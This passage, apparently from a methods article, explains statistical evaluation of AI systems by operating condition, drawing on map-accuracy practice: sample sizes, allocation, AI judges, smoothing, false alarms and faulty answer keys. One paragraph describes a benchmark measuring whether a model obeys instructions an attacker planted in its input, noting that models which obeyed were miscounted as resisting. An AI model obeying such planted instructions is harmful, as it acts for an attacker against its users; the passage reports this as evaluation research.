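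These results don't establish a general rate at which discovered slices are real. As the last row shows, the check used so few questions that it would miss a real 15-point gap at least nine times in ten. The study does show that a weak slice found in one or two hundred questions is only a tentative finding. An evaluator should confirm it on fresh items before adding it to the list of conditions.

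### Cutting down 4,096 cells

Even a sensible list of conditions can produce too many combinations to test in full. Suppose an evaluator picks six conditions for an agent: language, task length, tools, budget, web access and file format. If each has four levels, there are 4⁶, or 4,096, combinations. At 50 tests per combination, a minimum mapmakers often use for each stratum, the full grid would take 204,800 tests.

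The simplest alternative is to report each condition separately, which takes only 24 figures, and every test contributes to six of them. But each figure averages over the other five conditions. An agent might do well in Yoruba and well on long tasks but fail on long tasks in Yoruba. Starting from a standard setup and changing one condition at a time takes 19 cells and has the same weakness.

Software testers use combinatorial designs to catch such interactions. Six conditions contain 240 pairs of levels, such as "Yoruba with a frozen web", and about 20 well-chosen cells can include every pair at least once. To cover all 1,280 combinations of three levels, 64 cells are enough. These designs are efficient at revealing failures but poor at measuring how often they occur, because with one test per cell most pairs are tested only once or twice. Richard and colleagues add that the designs are harder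 to build when some combinations are impossible, and that an agent can take quite different paths on two requests from the same cell.

Another approach is to keep the cells that people use most. Suppose each condition has one main level that accounts for 80% of use, and the conditions are independent. The most common cell then covers only 26% of use. Adding every cell that differs from it in one condition brings the total to 19 cells and 66% of use, and allowing two differences brings it to 154 cells and 90%. The other 3,942 cells account for the remaining 10%. A failure could be severe in some of them, so someone has to look through them for those cases.

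Merging levels also shrinks the grid, to 64 cells if each condition has two levels instead of four. For maps, Tyukavina and colleagues likewise advise combining small classes into broader strata, since a map of changes from every class to every other would otherwise have far too many strata. Merging levels for sampling is safe because the evaluator can keep the detailed labels, but merging them in a report can hide important differences, as when the driving data grouped people leaving dinner with people leaving bars.

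A statistical model can estimate performance in cells that nobody tested. A regression that gives each level its own effect needs 19 coefficients, and one that also gives each pair of levels its own effect needs 154. Barocas and colleagues recommend regression partly because it can adjust for groups that differ in other ways, though they warn that it often relies on strong assumptions. If three conditions together cause a failure, neither regression would predict it. Decision trees can find such combinations by repeatedly splitting the data where error rates differ most, but they also pick up patterns due to chance.

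| Method | Size | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full grid | 4,096 cells | Cost |
| Each condition separately | 24 figures | Hides interactions |
| One change at a time | 19 cells | Hides interactions |
| Every pair of levels | About 20 cells | Finds faults but barely measures rates |
| Every combination of three | 64 cells | Finds faults but barely measures rates |
| Most-used cells | 154 cells for 90% of use | Omits rare, severe cases |
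| Two levels per condition | 64 cells | Hides differences within merged levels |
| Regression with pairs | 154 coefficients | Depends on the model's assumptions |

Evaluators can combine these methods. For most products, it seems reasonable to choose two or three conditions for the main report before testing, based on how people use the system and where failures would do most harm. Three conditions with four levels each make 64 combinations, which is still a lot, but a report can give one figure for each of the 12 levels and add the few combinations that matter most. The evaluator can set the other conditions at random, in proportion to use, and record them for every test. Recording them takes little effort and lets others search later for combinations where the system performs poorly.

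## How many tests does each condition need?

An evaluator who has chosen the conditions still has to decide how many tests to run under each one. If the system succeeds on a share p of cases and the evaluator wants a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus d, the number of randomly chosen tests needed is about:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

The evaluator has to guess p in advance, from a pilot or similar systems. In an example from Tyukavina and colleagues, an expected accuracy of 90% and a margin of 2 points require 864 tests. Few evaluators can run that many for every condition, so it is often more useful to solve the formula for the margin that a given number of tests achieves.

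| Tests | Margin at 90% success | Margin at 60% success | Failure rate still possible if no test fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±8 points | ±14 points | 6% |
| 100 | ±6 points | ±10 points | 3% |
| 200 | ±4 points | ±7 points | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | ±2 points | ±3 points | 0.3% |

Halving the margin takes four times as many tests. Comparing two conditions takes more tests of each, because both scores are uncertain. If a system scores 90% in English and 80% in Yoruba on 50 tests each, the gap is 10 points with a margin of ±14, so the system might be equally accurate in both languages. With 200 tests each, the margin on the gap falls to ±7.

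The precision of an estimate depends on the number of tests and hardly at all on the number of cases they represent. Two hundred random tests give almost the same precision for ten million requests as for a hundred thousand. People planning a sample often ask what percentage of the cases they should test, but Tyukavina and colleagues call it a common misconception that sample size should be set this way.

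The formula assumes that every test adds new information. Fifty questions about the same contract may all fail for the same reason, in which case they give far less information than fifty independent tests. Olofsson and colleagues cite a study of land cover in Europe in which a block of land 10 km on each side gave no more information than 25 separate random points.

The last column of the table covers the case where no test fails. The usual formula then gives a margin of zero, which is wrong. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for f gives an upper limit of roughly 3/n. A system that passes all 50 of its tests could still fail on about one request in 17. (Tyukavina and colleagues use a different interval with slightly lower limits, 4.5% for 50 tests and 2.3% for 100.) Showing that a failure rate is below one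 in a thousand takes about 3,000 tests without a failure.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose an evaluator can run 400 tests of the agent described earlier, which succeeds on 95% of tasks under ten minutes but only 40% of those over four hours. Its first user's tasks fall into the four lengths in the proportions 70/20/8/2. Proportional allocation divides the tests in those same proportions, and equal allocation gives each length the same number. Neyman allocation makes the average success rate, weighted by share of use, as precise as possible. It gives condition i a number of tests proportional to wᵢ × √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)), where w is the share of use and p the success rate, so conditions get more tests if they are common or have success rates near 50%.

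Olofsson and colleagues recommend a compromise for maps, which is to give each rare class 50 to 100 units and divide the rest by area. The last row below applies this to the agent, with 75 tests for each of the two rarer lengths.

| Allocation | Under 10 min | 10 min to 1 h | 1 to 4 h | Over 4 h | Margin on the average | Margin on tasks over 4 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 280 | 80 | 32 | 8 | ±2.6 points | ±34 points |
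| Neyman | 235 | 93 | 57 | 15 | ±2.5 points | ±25 points |
| Equal | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | ±3.3 points | ±10 points |
| Compromise | 194 | 56 | 75 | 75 | ±2.8 points | ±11 points |

Proportional allocation includes so few long tasks that the success rate on them could be anywhere from 6% to 74%. The compromise allocation widens the margin of error on the overall average by 0.2 points but cuts the margin on long tasks to a third of its size.

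Olofsson and colleagues used a similar calculation in the forest-change example, where they gave each change class 75 pixels. They guessed the accuracies and worked out the standard errors that several allocations would produce. Proportional allocation would have put only 13 pixels in deforestation, and the standard error of that class's user's accuracy would have been 13 points, compared with 5 for the allocation they chose. The standard error of overall accuracy was almost the same for both, at 1.0 and 1.1 points. Equal allocation would have measured user's accuracy even more precisely, but the standard error of the deforestation area would have been 29% larger.

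The mapmakers' usual minimum of 50 units per stratum is a rule of thumb from 1979, and the 2025 protocol suggests 75 to 150 when user's accuracy is the priority. If an AI report is mainly meant to show performance under each condition, it is probably best to run roughly the same number of tests for each. Readers will use the system in different mixes of conditions, so there is little reason to optimize the sample for one overall average.

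An evaluator who doesn't know the success rates can run a pilot and then add tests where they are most needed. In an example from Nepal, Tyukavina and colleagues began with 100 pixels in each of six strata. They estimated from this pilot that forest loss covered 2.9% of the country, with a standard error about a fifth of the estimate. To halve that error, Neyman allocation called for 1,366 pixels, with 580 in one stratum and none in another. The formula assigns no pixels to a stratum when all its pilot labels agree, even though 3% of the stratum could still have the other label after 100 agreeing labels. Anyone looking for rare failures should therefore set a minimum number of tests for every condition and keep to it even where the formula calls for fewer.

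### Why the tests must be a probability sample

These calculations all assume a probability sample. If the evaluator doesn't know each case's chance of selection, they cannot weight the results correctly. The standard error also assumes random draws, so it means little for cases somebody picked because they looked interesting.

In deployed AI systems, the conversations that people grade are often those that drew a complaint or triggered a filter. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), statisticians at the University of California, Santa Cruz, show the effect of this selection in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*. They used PRISM, a dataset of 68,371 responses from 21 language models. Users rated each response from 1 to 100 and chose the ones they preferred. Chosen responses had an average rating of 82, and rejected ones 54.

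Kawano and colleagues drew samples in which a rejected response was about twice as likely to appear as a chosen one, then analyzed them as if they were random. The distortion was mild, with a correlation of only about 0.03 between a response's rating and its presence in the sample. They repeated this 100 times for 63 combinations of model and conversation type. The bias persisted as the samples grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true average far less often than they should have.

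A rough calculation shows why more data did not help. If users chose 40% of the responses, the true average rating would be 65, but a sample skewed in this way would give about 61. With around 108 ratings per combination, the margin is about ±5 points, so an interval centred on 61 still includes 65. Doubling the number of ratings narrows the margin to about ±3 points, so the interval no longer includes 65 and the evaluator becomes more confident in the wrong answer.

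A company can still use flagged conversations if it treats flagged and unflagged ones as two strata and draws a random sample from each. It should also report any gaps in those samples. Olofsson and colleagues ask mapmakers to state how many sampled pixels they could not label because of cloud, and an evaluator could likewise state how many runs crashed or timed out.

Benchmarks are easier to sample because the evaluator controls which questions to use. Some methods use earlier models' results to choose a small set of informative questions, then predict a new model's full score from its answers to them. Kawano and colleagues cite a comparison in which none of these methods consistently beat a random subset once the new model was more accurate than the earlier ones.

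### Saving human labels with an AI judge

When experts have to grade the answers, their time limits the number of tests. One way to stretch it is to have an AI judge grade every answer, have people grade a random sample, and use the sample to correct the judge. This is called prediction-powered inference:

estimate = average judge score over all cases + average of (human grade − judge score) over the sample

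Suppose a condition covers 1,000 answers and the judge passes 85% of them. People grade 50 of those answers and pass 40. The judge passes 44 of the same 50, accepting five that people rejected and rejecting one that they accepted. Its pass rate on the sample is therefore 8 points too high, so the estimated pass rate for the condition is 85 − 8, or 77%. The margin of error is about ±9 points, compared with ±11 using the 50 human grades alone.

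Survey statisticians have long known this formula as the difference estimator. Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* that the two are the same when estimating an average. AI evaluators can therefore use decades of existing results on variance and sample design. The connection also makes clear that the method needs a probability sample. In the PRISM data, an AI judge's scores differed by only about 5 points between chosen and rejected responses, while users' ratings differed by 28, so correcting with the judge's scores would not have removed the bias.

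A bad judge can make the estimate worse, because the margin of error depends on how much the differences between human and judge grades vary. If the two sets of grades have the same spread, subtracting the judge's score reduces the noise only when the correlation between them is above 0.5. A tuned version of the method therefore multiplies the judge's scores by a factor λ, estimated from the data, which falls towards zero when the judge is uninformative. In *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) let λ differ between strata, because a judge may be good at checking an answer about the capital of France but poor at deciding whether advice on cooking a hamburger is acceptable.

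Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, works out how many human grades a judge can save. The formula can be rearranged as:

n = N / [1 + (N/n* − 1) / (1 − R²)]

- n* is the number of human grades the evaluator would need without a judge.
- N is the number of answers the judge grades.
- R² is the share of the variation in human grades that the judge's scores explain.
- n is the number of human grades still needed.

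If n* is 200, the judge grades 2,000 answers and R² is 0.70, then 65 human grades are enough. The number of human grades cannot fall below n*(1 − R²), which is 60 here, however many answers the judge grades. With an R² of 0.10 the minimum is 180, so the judge saves at most 20 human grades.

An evaluator has to estimate R² from a pilot, and it may vary a lot between conditions. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and AI judges (weighted kappa) ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects of the task. An evaluator who assumed the average R² everywhere would collect too few human grades where the judge is weakest. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes*, by Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix (2026), adapts Neyman's rule to this problem by assigning more human grades to strata where the judge's errors vary more.

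Using the judge's scores only as strata for sampling, as described earlier, is simpler and works nearly as well. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, using datasets where all the human grades were already known. They sorted answers into ten groups by judge score and drew the same fraction of each for people to grade. After that, the best correction they tried reduced mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%. Sampling some groups more heavily sometimes helped a good deal, but it made the estimates worse where the judge was confident and people's grades varied. Drawing the same fraction from each group seems the right place to start, and it doesn't require estimating λ.

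### Borrowing strength from other conditions

Even with a judge, a rare condition may have only 20 or 30 human grades. Government statisticians have the same problem when a national survey reaches only a few households in each town. Their solution is small area estimation, which combines a town's own data with a prediction based on all the towns. Its standard model, which Robert Fay and Roger Herriot published in 1979 to estimate incomes in small places, gives each condition the estimate:

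γz + (1 − γ)m, where γ = σ² / (σ² + d)

Here z is the condition's own measured result and d is that result's variance. The prediction m comes from a regression across all conditions, and σ² is the variance of the true values around such predictions. When a condition has many tests, d is small, γ is close to 1 and the estimate stays near z, but with few tests the estimate moves towards m. Statisticians call this movement shrinkage, or smoothing.

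Kawano and colleagues feed the result of tuned prediction-powered inference into this model as z. They tested the combination on Microsoft's language model phi-4, using 9,324 questions of 34 types from five benchmarks. All the answers were already known, so they could estimate phi-4's accuracy on each type from a 10% sample, about 27 questions per type, and compare the estimates with the true values. They did this 100 times.

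The methods need an auxiliary, which is extra information about every question. The weak auxiliary was whether a small model specialized in mathematics had answered the question correctly, and its correlation with phi-4's results was 0.31. The strong auxiliary was the share of about 2,200 earlier models that had answered correctly, and its correlation was 0.61. The table gives the root mean squared error, a measure of the typical error, in percentage points.

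| Method | Weak auxiliary | Strong auxiliary |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled questions only | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 10.6 | 7.4 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 8.0 | 7.4 |
| Fay–Herriot model | 7.8 | 6.7 |
| Tuned inference, then Fay–Herriot | 7.5 | 6.1 |
| The same, borrowing most within each benchmark | 7.2 | 5.9 |

With the strong auxiliary, the best method reduced the error from 8.2 to 5.9 points on a 100-point scale. Pooling the question types without an auxiliary reduced it only to 8.0 points, so most of the gain came from the auxiliary. Doubling the number of sampled questions, with no modelling, would have reduced the error to 5.6 points, so the best method was equivalent to having slightly less than twice as many labels. With the weak auxiliary, plain prediction-powered inference gave a larger error than ignoring the auxiliary.

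That saving is substantial, but it depends on a strong auxiliary, which not every tester has. Thousands of models have taken these public benchmarks, whereas a company testing an agent on its own invoices has no such results to draw on. It may be able to use an AI judge instead. On the PRISM ratings, smoothing with a judge's scores and simple facts about each response, such as its length, cut the error from 2.5 to 1.5 points on the 100-point scale.

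### When smoothing hides a failure

Evaluators test by condition to find where a system fails, as well as to get estimates with low average error. Shrinkage can make those failures harder to find because it pulls the estimates for the failing conditions towards the rest.

Suppose an agent succeeds on 15 of 25 tests in Yoruba, or 60%, while the model predicts 80% from the agent's results in other languages. The variance of the measurement is 0.6 × 0.4 / 25, or 0.0096. If true success rates typically differ from their predictions by 10 points, σ² is 0.01 and γ is 0.51. The reported figure is 0.51 × 60% + 0.49 × 80%, or about 70%. A buyer who requires at least 65% would reject the agent on the measured result and accept it on the smoothed one.

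When an evaluator measures many conditions with few tests each, the lowest scores are usually partly due to bad luck, so smoothing them upwards makes them more accurate on average. But this relies on Yoruba being like the other languages in the model. If the agent's true success rate in Yoruba is 40% and the test measures exactly that, the smoothed estimate is about 60%, with an interval from 46% to 73% that excludes the true rate. Smoothing also pulls scores most strongly towards the average in conditions with few tests, which are often the ones that nobody has examined closely.

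Kawano and colleagues propose a form of cross-validation for choosing between methods. They split the sample into five parts, fit each method on four, and compare its estimates with the plain average of the fifth, then correct for the noise in that average. On the PRISM data, the error estimated this way was within 7% of the true error, whereas cross-validation without the correction overstated it fourfold. This is a good check on a method as a whole, but the score averages over all conditions, so a method could score well even if its estimate for one condition is far off. The coverage of their intervals, about 95%, is also an average over conditions.

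Other checks can keep smoothing from hiding a single failing condition. The simplest is to print the measured result and the number of tests beside every smoothed figure. An evaluator can also divide the gap between measurement and prediction by √(σ² + d), which is 14 points in this example. A measured 60% is 1.4 times that amount below the prediction, which is unremarkable, but a measured 40% is 2.9 times that amount below and suggests that the prediction does not fit Yoruba. The best remedy is to run more tests wherever the measured result is worrying. With 200 tests and the same 60% success, γ rises to 0.89 and the smoothed figure falls to 62%. For safety decisions, it seems wise to require both the measured and smoothed results to pass.

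### False alarms across many conditions

Testing many conditions produces false alarms, just as searching for weak slices does. If a system meets its target of 90% under all 20 conditions and an evaluator tests each one independently at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, so with 20 tests, each p-value must be 0.25% or lower. This keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%, even if the tests are related. Holm's method gives the same guarantee and finds at least as many significant results. It compares the smallest p-value with 5%/20, the next with 5%/19 and so on, stopping at the first p-value that is too large.

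The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead aims to keep the expected share of false alarms among all alarms to 5%. The evaluator ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times 0.25%, and reports that condition and all those with smaller p-values. If the four smallest p-values are 0.1%, 0.4%, 0.6% and 0.9% and the others are all above 10%, the evaluator would report one condition under Bonferroni or Holm and four under Benjamini–Hochberg.

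Stricter significance levels require more tests. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the success rate under one condition is 80% rather than 90%, an evaluator needs about 86 tests at the 5% level but 155 with the Bonferroni correction. Without the extra tests, the correction reduces false alarms but makes the evaluator miss more real failures, which is often the more serious mistake.

The evaluator can avoid much of this extra testing by confirming failures on fresh cases, as with weak slices. If both rounds use the 5% level, a condition that meets the target has at most a 0.25% chance of failing both, so the chance of a false alarm among all 20 conditions is again about 5%. Few conditions reach the second round, so the evaluator can run many tests on each.

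### What testing costs

Suppose an expert takes 15 minutes to grade an answer. For the report suggested earlier, with three conditions of four levels each, 800 well-balanced tests put 200 in each of the 12 levels. The margin of error is then about ±4 points at a 90% success rate, and grading takes 200 hours. Accepting ±8 points cuts grading to 50 hours.

Running the system can also be expensive. Kawano and colleagues cite a cost of $9,337 to run one model through HELM, a large suite of benchmarks. Judging responses with AI is much cheaper, and they scored all 68,371 PRISM responses this way for about six dollars. An evaluator should therefore have an AI judge score every response and have people score only the random sample.

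The CEOS protocol tells mapmakers to reserve at least 30% of a project's total budget for accuracy assessment, and to plan the assessment before making the map. The percentage is not a reliable guide for AI projects, because the number of tests depends on the precision required and the number of conditions, not on what the system cost to build. It would be far too much for a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars training a model, but may be about right for a small team adapting an existing model to read invoices. Planning and funding the assessment in advance makes sense for both, because testing is otherwise easy to cut when a project runs late.

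Testing costs recur with each update. Tyukavina and colleagues want a new assessment for each version of a map, but they name the lack of dedicated funding as a major obstacle. Mapmakers can reuse reference labels when they correct an old map, because the labels still describe the land as it was on that date. AI evaluators can also reuse an answer key, but when a new version of a system writes different reports or memos, someone has to grade the new ones.

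## What if the answer key is wrong?

The formulas so far treat every reference label as correct, but the labels contain several kinds of error, so mapmakers avoid calling them "ground truth".

Interpreters often disagree. Tyukavina and colleagues cite one study in which experts gave different labels in about 30% of cases. In another, interpreters agreed 88% of the time overall and 94% on water, but only 46% on disturbed land.

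The locations of reference points can also be slightly off. A point one pixel from its intended position may fall on the other side of a forest edge. In a simulation of a map that was 93% accurate, location errors of one pixel lowered the measured accuracy by 7.6%.

Classes also blur into each other. If forest means land with more than 70% tree cover, a pixel with 69% and a pixel with 71% need different labels, and few interpreters could reliably tell them apart.

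An ordinary error matrix blames the map for every disagreement, including those where the interpreter was wrong.

### How a perfect map can appear to miss half of a class

Suppose a perfect map has 10,000 pixels and one class covers 2% of the land. The interpreters recognize that class wherever it occurs, but they also wrongly mark 2% of the other land as that class.

| | Reference: class | Reference: other | Total |
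|---|---|---|---|
| **Map: class** | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| **Map: other** | 196 | 9,604 | 9,800 |
| **Total** | 396 | 9,604 | 10,000 |

The map includes every pixel of the class, but it appears to include only 200 of 396, a producer's accuracy of 51%. The class also appears to cover almost twice its true area. If it really covered half the land, the same interpreters would measure a producer's accuracy of 98%. The distortion is greater for a rare class because a small share of all the other land can be as large as the class. Tyukavina and colleagues give an extreme example, in which a class that covers 0.5% of a map appears to cover 20.3% when the reference labels are 80% accurate.

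A larger sample would not help, because it would only measure the wrong figure of 51% more precisely.

Reference errors can also make a map look better than it is. If the map above had made the same 196 mistakes as the interpreters, perhaps because both relied on the same blurry images, it would score 100% on every measure, even though half of what it showed as the class would be something else. Tyukavina and colleagues describe a simulation in which each set of reference labels shared errors with one of several maps. The map that shared a set's errors always ranked as the most accurate against that set, although the maps' true accuracies differed by up to 13 percentage points.

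### The mapmakers' safeguards

Olofsson and colleagues ask for reference labels that are considerably more accurate than the map. When field visits and sharper images are not available, interpreters can study the same images more carefully than an algorithm does. Hiding the map's label from interpreters helps prevent shared errors. The CEOS protocol rates independence from one to three stars, and the top rating also requires a separate organization to do the checking.

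In repeated labelling, several interpreters label the same cases alone, then discuss any disagreements until they reach a consensus. They can also record a second choice and mark labels they are unsure of. The analyst can then test how much the result depends on the doubtful cases, but should not drop them, because difficult places are part of the map.

If labelling the whole sample several times costs too much, several interpreters can label a random subset of it. The analyst uses their disagreements to widen the standard error, so that it reflects variation between interpreters as well as sampling. The wider standard error does not account for mistakes that all the interpreters make.

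The quality of reference labels matters more than their quantity. In one comparison that Tyukavina and colleagues cite, 100 reference sites with 99% accurate labels gave a better estimate of overall accuracy than 10,000 sites with 95% accurate labels. An analyst can also use a small, very carefully labeled sample to estimate the error rates in a larger, cheaper one and correct for them.

### Wrong answer keys in AI benchmarks

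In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to review questions in their own subfields from six benchmarks. They separated the models' real mistakes from faulty questions, wrong answer keys and graders that rejected correct answers. The table shows the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol before and after they dealt with these faults.

| Benchmark | Questions before | Questions after | Score before | Score after |
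|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 13% | 95% |
| PHYBench | 100 | 87 | 27% | 90% |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 82 | 83% | 92% |
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 116 | 47% | 79% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 49 | 61% | 87% |
| CritPt | 70 | 54 | 32% | 88% |

Going by the original scores, the model appears far better at UGPhysics's undergraduate questions than at PRISM-Physics's advanced ones. After the corrections, this 70-point gap almost disappears. PRISM-Physics and PHYBench use rule-based graders, which often failed to recognize a correct answer written in a different form than the key's. One grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had the equivalent √6P/18.

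Some of the new scores are more reliable than others. On HLE-Physics, the average number of correct answers fell from about 96 to 91, so the percentage rose because the physicists dropped questions. They reviewed only questions that the model had failed on every attempt, so they could not find faulty ones that it had passed, and the new score of 79% may be somewhat too high. The CMT-Benchmark result is more convincing because they repaired 29 questions and dropped only one.

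Answer keys in chemistry and biology have similar problems. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports on a review by the research company FutureHouse of the larger exam that includes HLE-Physics. The experts who checked the original exam spent only a few minutes on each question and were not required to check its accuracy fully.

A faulty test can also pass bad work. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended a newer programming test, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that advice in July, estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, and five engineers reviewed each one, forming their own view before they saw the automated analysis. Some tests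 rejected working code over details that the instructions never mentioned, while others accepted incomplete code. The best models passed 80% of the tasks, so if 30% were broken, they must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

Sometimes the definition behind a label is wrong. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) describes defects that change the labels in eight of 24 benchmarks for detecting AI misbehavior. One of these benchmarks tests whether a model obeys instructions that an attacker has planted in its input, but counts the attack as successful only if the model also does the planted task correctly. In 83 of the 89 responses recorded as resisting the attack, the model had obeyed the planted instructions but got the answer wrong.

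### Hard cases and bad labels

Wrong labels are especially common among the cases that models find hardest. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, studied ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, using new labels that people had given to its 50,000 validation images. By these labels, 11.1% of the original ones were wrong. The share rose to 28% among images that one common classifier got wrong, and to 61% among images that all 66 classifiers got wrong. "Hard cases" may look like a useful operating condition, but if an evaluator picks them because earlier models failed on them, the score may mainly reflect bad labels. (Checking the key is uncertain too. A second relabeling agreed with the first on whether the original label was right for only 86% of images.)

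Correcting the labels does not always change scores much. In ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark made from images that a model kept failing on, 32% of the images taken from ImageNet have no correct label. Yet when Guo rescored models on those images, the best model's accuracy changed by only one point and no model in the top ten moved more than two places. But according to *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), when the leading systems are within a point of each other, a few percent of wrong labels can decide their order.

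Errors also spread, because developers often build new benchmarks from old ones. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces some of the wrong labels in seven benchmarks to their source datasets. One reward model, which scores other models' answers, matched the wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. It may have been trained on the answer key, in which case a faulty key would favor it, much as shared errors favored one map in the simulation.

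### How a judge can create a gap between languages

When an AI judge grades a system's answers, the judge's verdicts become the reference labels. Suppose a system gives bad answers 5% of the time in each of two languages. The judge marks every bad answer as a failure, but it also marks 2% of good answers as failures in the first language and 10% in the second.

| | First language | Second language |
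|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 5% | 5% |
| Good answers wrongly failed | 2% of 95% = 1.9% | 10% of 95% = 9.5% |
| **Reported failure rate** | **6.9%** | **14.5%** |

The evaluator would report failure rates of about 7% and 15%, and the developer might try to fix a nonexistent weakness in the second language.

A judge that is more lenient in one language can hide a real difference in performance. If the system fails 5% of the time in the first language and 15% in the second, but the judge catches every failure in the first and only a third in the second, both reported failure rates will be 5%. Even a judge with the same error rates in every language distorts comparisons. If it passes 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, true success rates of 90% and 50% are reported as 84% and 60%, which shrinks the gap from 40 points to 24.

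The quality of real AI judges varies by language. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) surveys 33 papers that used AI judges in such settings. One found that verdicts were inconsistent across 25 languages (Fleiss' kappa of about 0.3), with the worst results in languages that have little training data. Another found that judges agreed less with people in Bengali and Odia. A third found that GPT-4 tended to give higher scores when people's opinions differed, especially in less-resourced languages and those with non-Latin scripts. This error is lenient, so some AI systems may be worse in these languages than their scores suggest.

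Of the 33 papers, 23 compared the judge with people or trusted labels in at least one language, sometimes only in English. Eight made no such comparison, and three of those eight used the judge on answers in less-resourced languages.

The length and subject of an answer also affect how reliable judges are. Judges tend to prefer longer answers regardless of quality, and they agree less with people about answers that depend on local culture. Epstein (2026) cites a test in *Thumb on the scale* in which judges were unstable on outputs averaging more than 9,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

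### Correcting the judge within each condition

An evaluator can correct the reported rate if people grade some of the same answers as the judge. The formula comes from a 1978 method for imperfect tests, such as medical screening, which Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply to AI judges. In terms of failures:

f = (r − e) / (s − e)

- f is the estimated true failure rate.
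- r is the failure rate the judge reports.
- s is the share of real failures the judge catches.
- e is the share of good answers it wrongly fails.

For the second language, (14.5% − 10%) / (100% − 10%) gives 5%, the same as for the first. This formula also turns the 3.96% that the interpreters marked on the perfect map back into 2%.

The evaluator has to estimate the judge's error rates separately in each language. If the evaluator pooled equal numbers of good answers from both languages, e would be 6%. The corrected failure rates would then be about 1% and 9%, and the false gap between them would be slightly wider than before the correction.

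A correction also adds uncertainty. Suppose the judge grades 2,000 answers in the second language and people grade a random 200 of them. The corrected estimate has a margin of error of about ±5 points, while the 200 human grades alone would give ±3. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that extra verdicts from the judge help so little because they cannot reduce the uncertainty about the judge's error rates. Lee and colleagues found that none of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena data was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat human grades alone, although one judge was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

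If the human-graded answers are a random sample from the same condition, tuned prediction-powered inference works better, giving a margin of about ±2.6 points in this example. The formula above is more useful when the human-graded set contains a different share of bad answers, perhaps because someone collected it earlier or deliberately included many failures. Lee and colleagues simulated such a mismatch, and their estimate remained unbiased while the one from prediction-powered inference did not. The formula still assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates in both sets. If the judge makes more errors on long answers and only one set contains them, the correction will be wrong.

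Both methods treat the human grades as correct, so the mapmakers' safeguards apply here too. Graders should not see the judge's verdict, and at least some answers need more than one grader.

### What to report about a judge

Epstein borrows ideas from wargames, in which a referee decides whether each player's move succeeds and often no correct answer exists. The experiment used 378 moves from nine scripted games. AI judges set each move's difficulty, and a die roll, kept the same throughout, determined whether it succeeded. When judges could only adjust a difficulty set by the rulebook, running the same judge again changed 3–6% of outcomes. When they set the difficulty themselves, a second run changed 14–16%. Switching to another company's model changed only about three percentage points more than that.

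An average can hide such changes. A panel of four AI judges reversed 40 of the rulebook's outcomes, but the number of successful moves rose by only eight. One published finding of the exercise depended on 15 rulings, and every repeat run changed how often it appeared. A score for a rare condition can be just as unstable.

Epstein proposes that anyone who uses an AI judge publish a statement with eight items:

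1. How the judge decides, including how far it may depart from the scoring guide and whether it may abstain.
2. The exact model, its settings and the software around it.
3. The full scoring guide and the order in which the judge saw the items.
4. How often different judges agree.
5. How much of the final score, or of its variance, comes from the judge.
6. How many items people checked, who they were and how often they disagreed with the judge.
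7. How many graded items each main conclusion rests on.
8. How often the same judge changes its verdict on a second run.

Most of this takes little work. Only the last item requires running the judge again, though someone has to do the human check. Epstein has not yet tested whether the wargame results apply to ordinary AI grading.

The human check is the most important item for results split by condition. A judge that always fails the same 10% of good answers in one language would make the same errors on a second run, so repeating the run would not reveal them. A single disagreement rate would not reveal them either, because it averages over languages and combines good answers failed with bad answers passed. Evaluators should therefore report, for each condition, how many good and bad answers people checked and what share of each the judge got wrong.

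The judge's own confidence is a poor substitute for this check. In Epstein's experiment, the four panel members could answer "not sure" but never did in 1,511 rulings. How much they disagreed also did not indicate which rulings differed from the rulebook's.

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes a good example of a human check. Five experts labeled a stratified sample of 135 items for each judging task. The judges' kappas with the majority label ranged from 0.77 to 0.84, within the range of kappas between pairs of experts, which supports the benchmark's overall scores. But the benchmark covers six scientific disciplines, and an even split would put only about 22 items in each, too few to tell whether a judge is less reliable in one of them.

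## Does a measured result hold where nobody tested?

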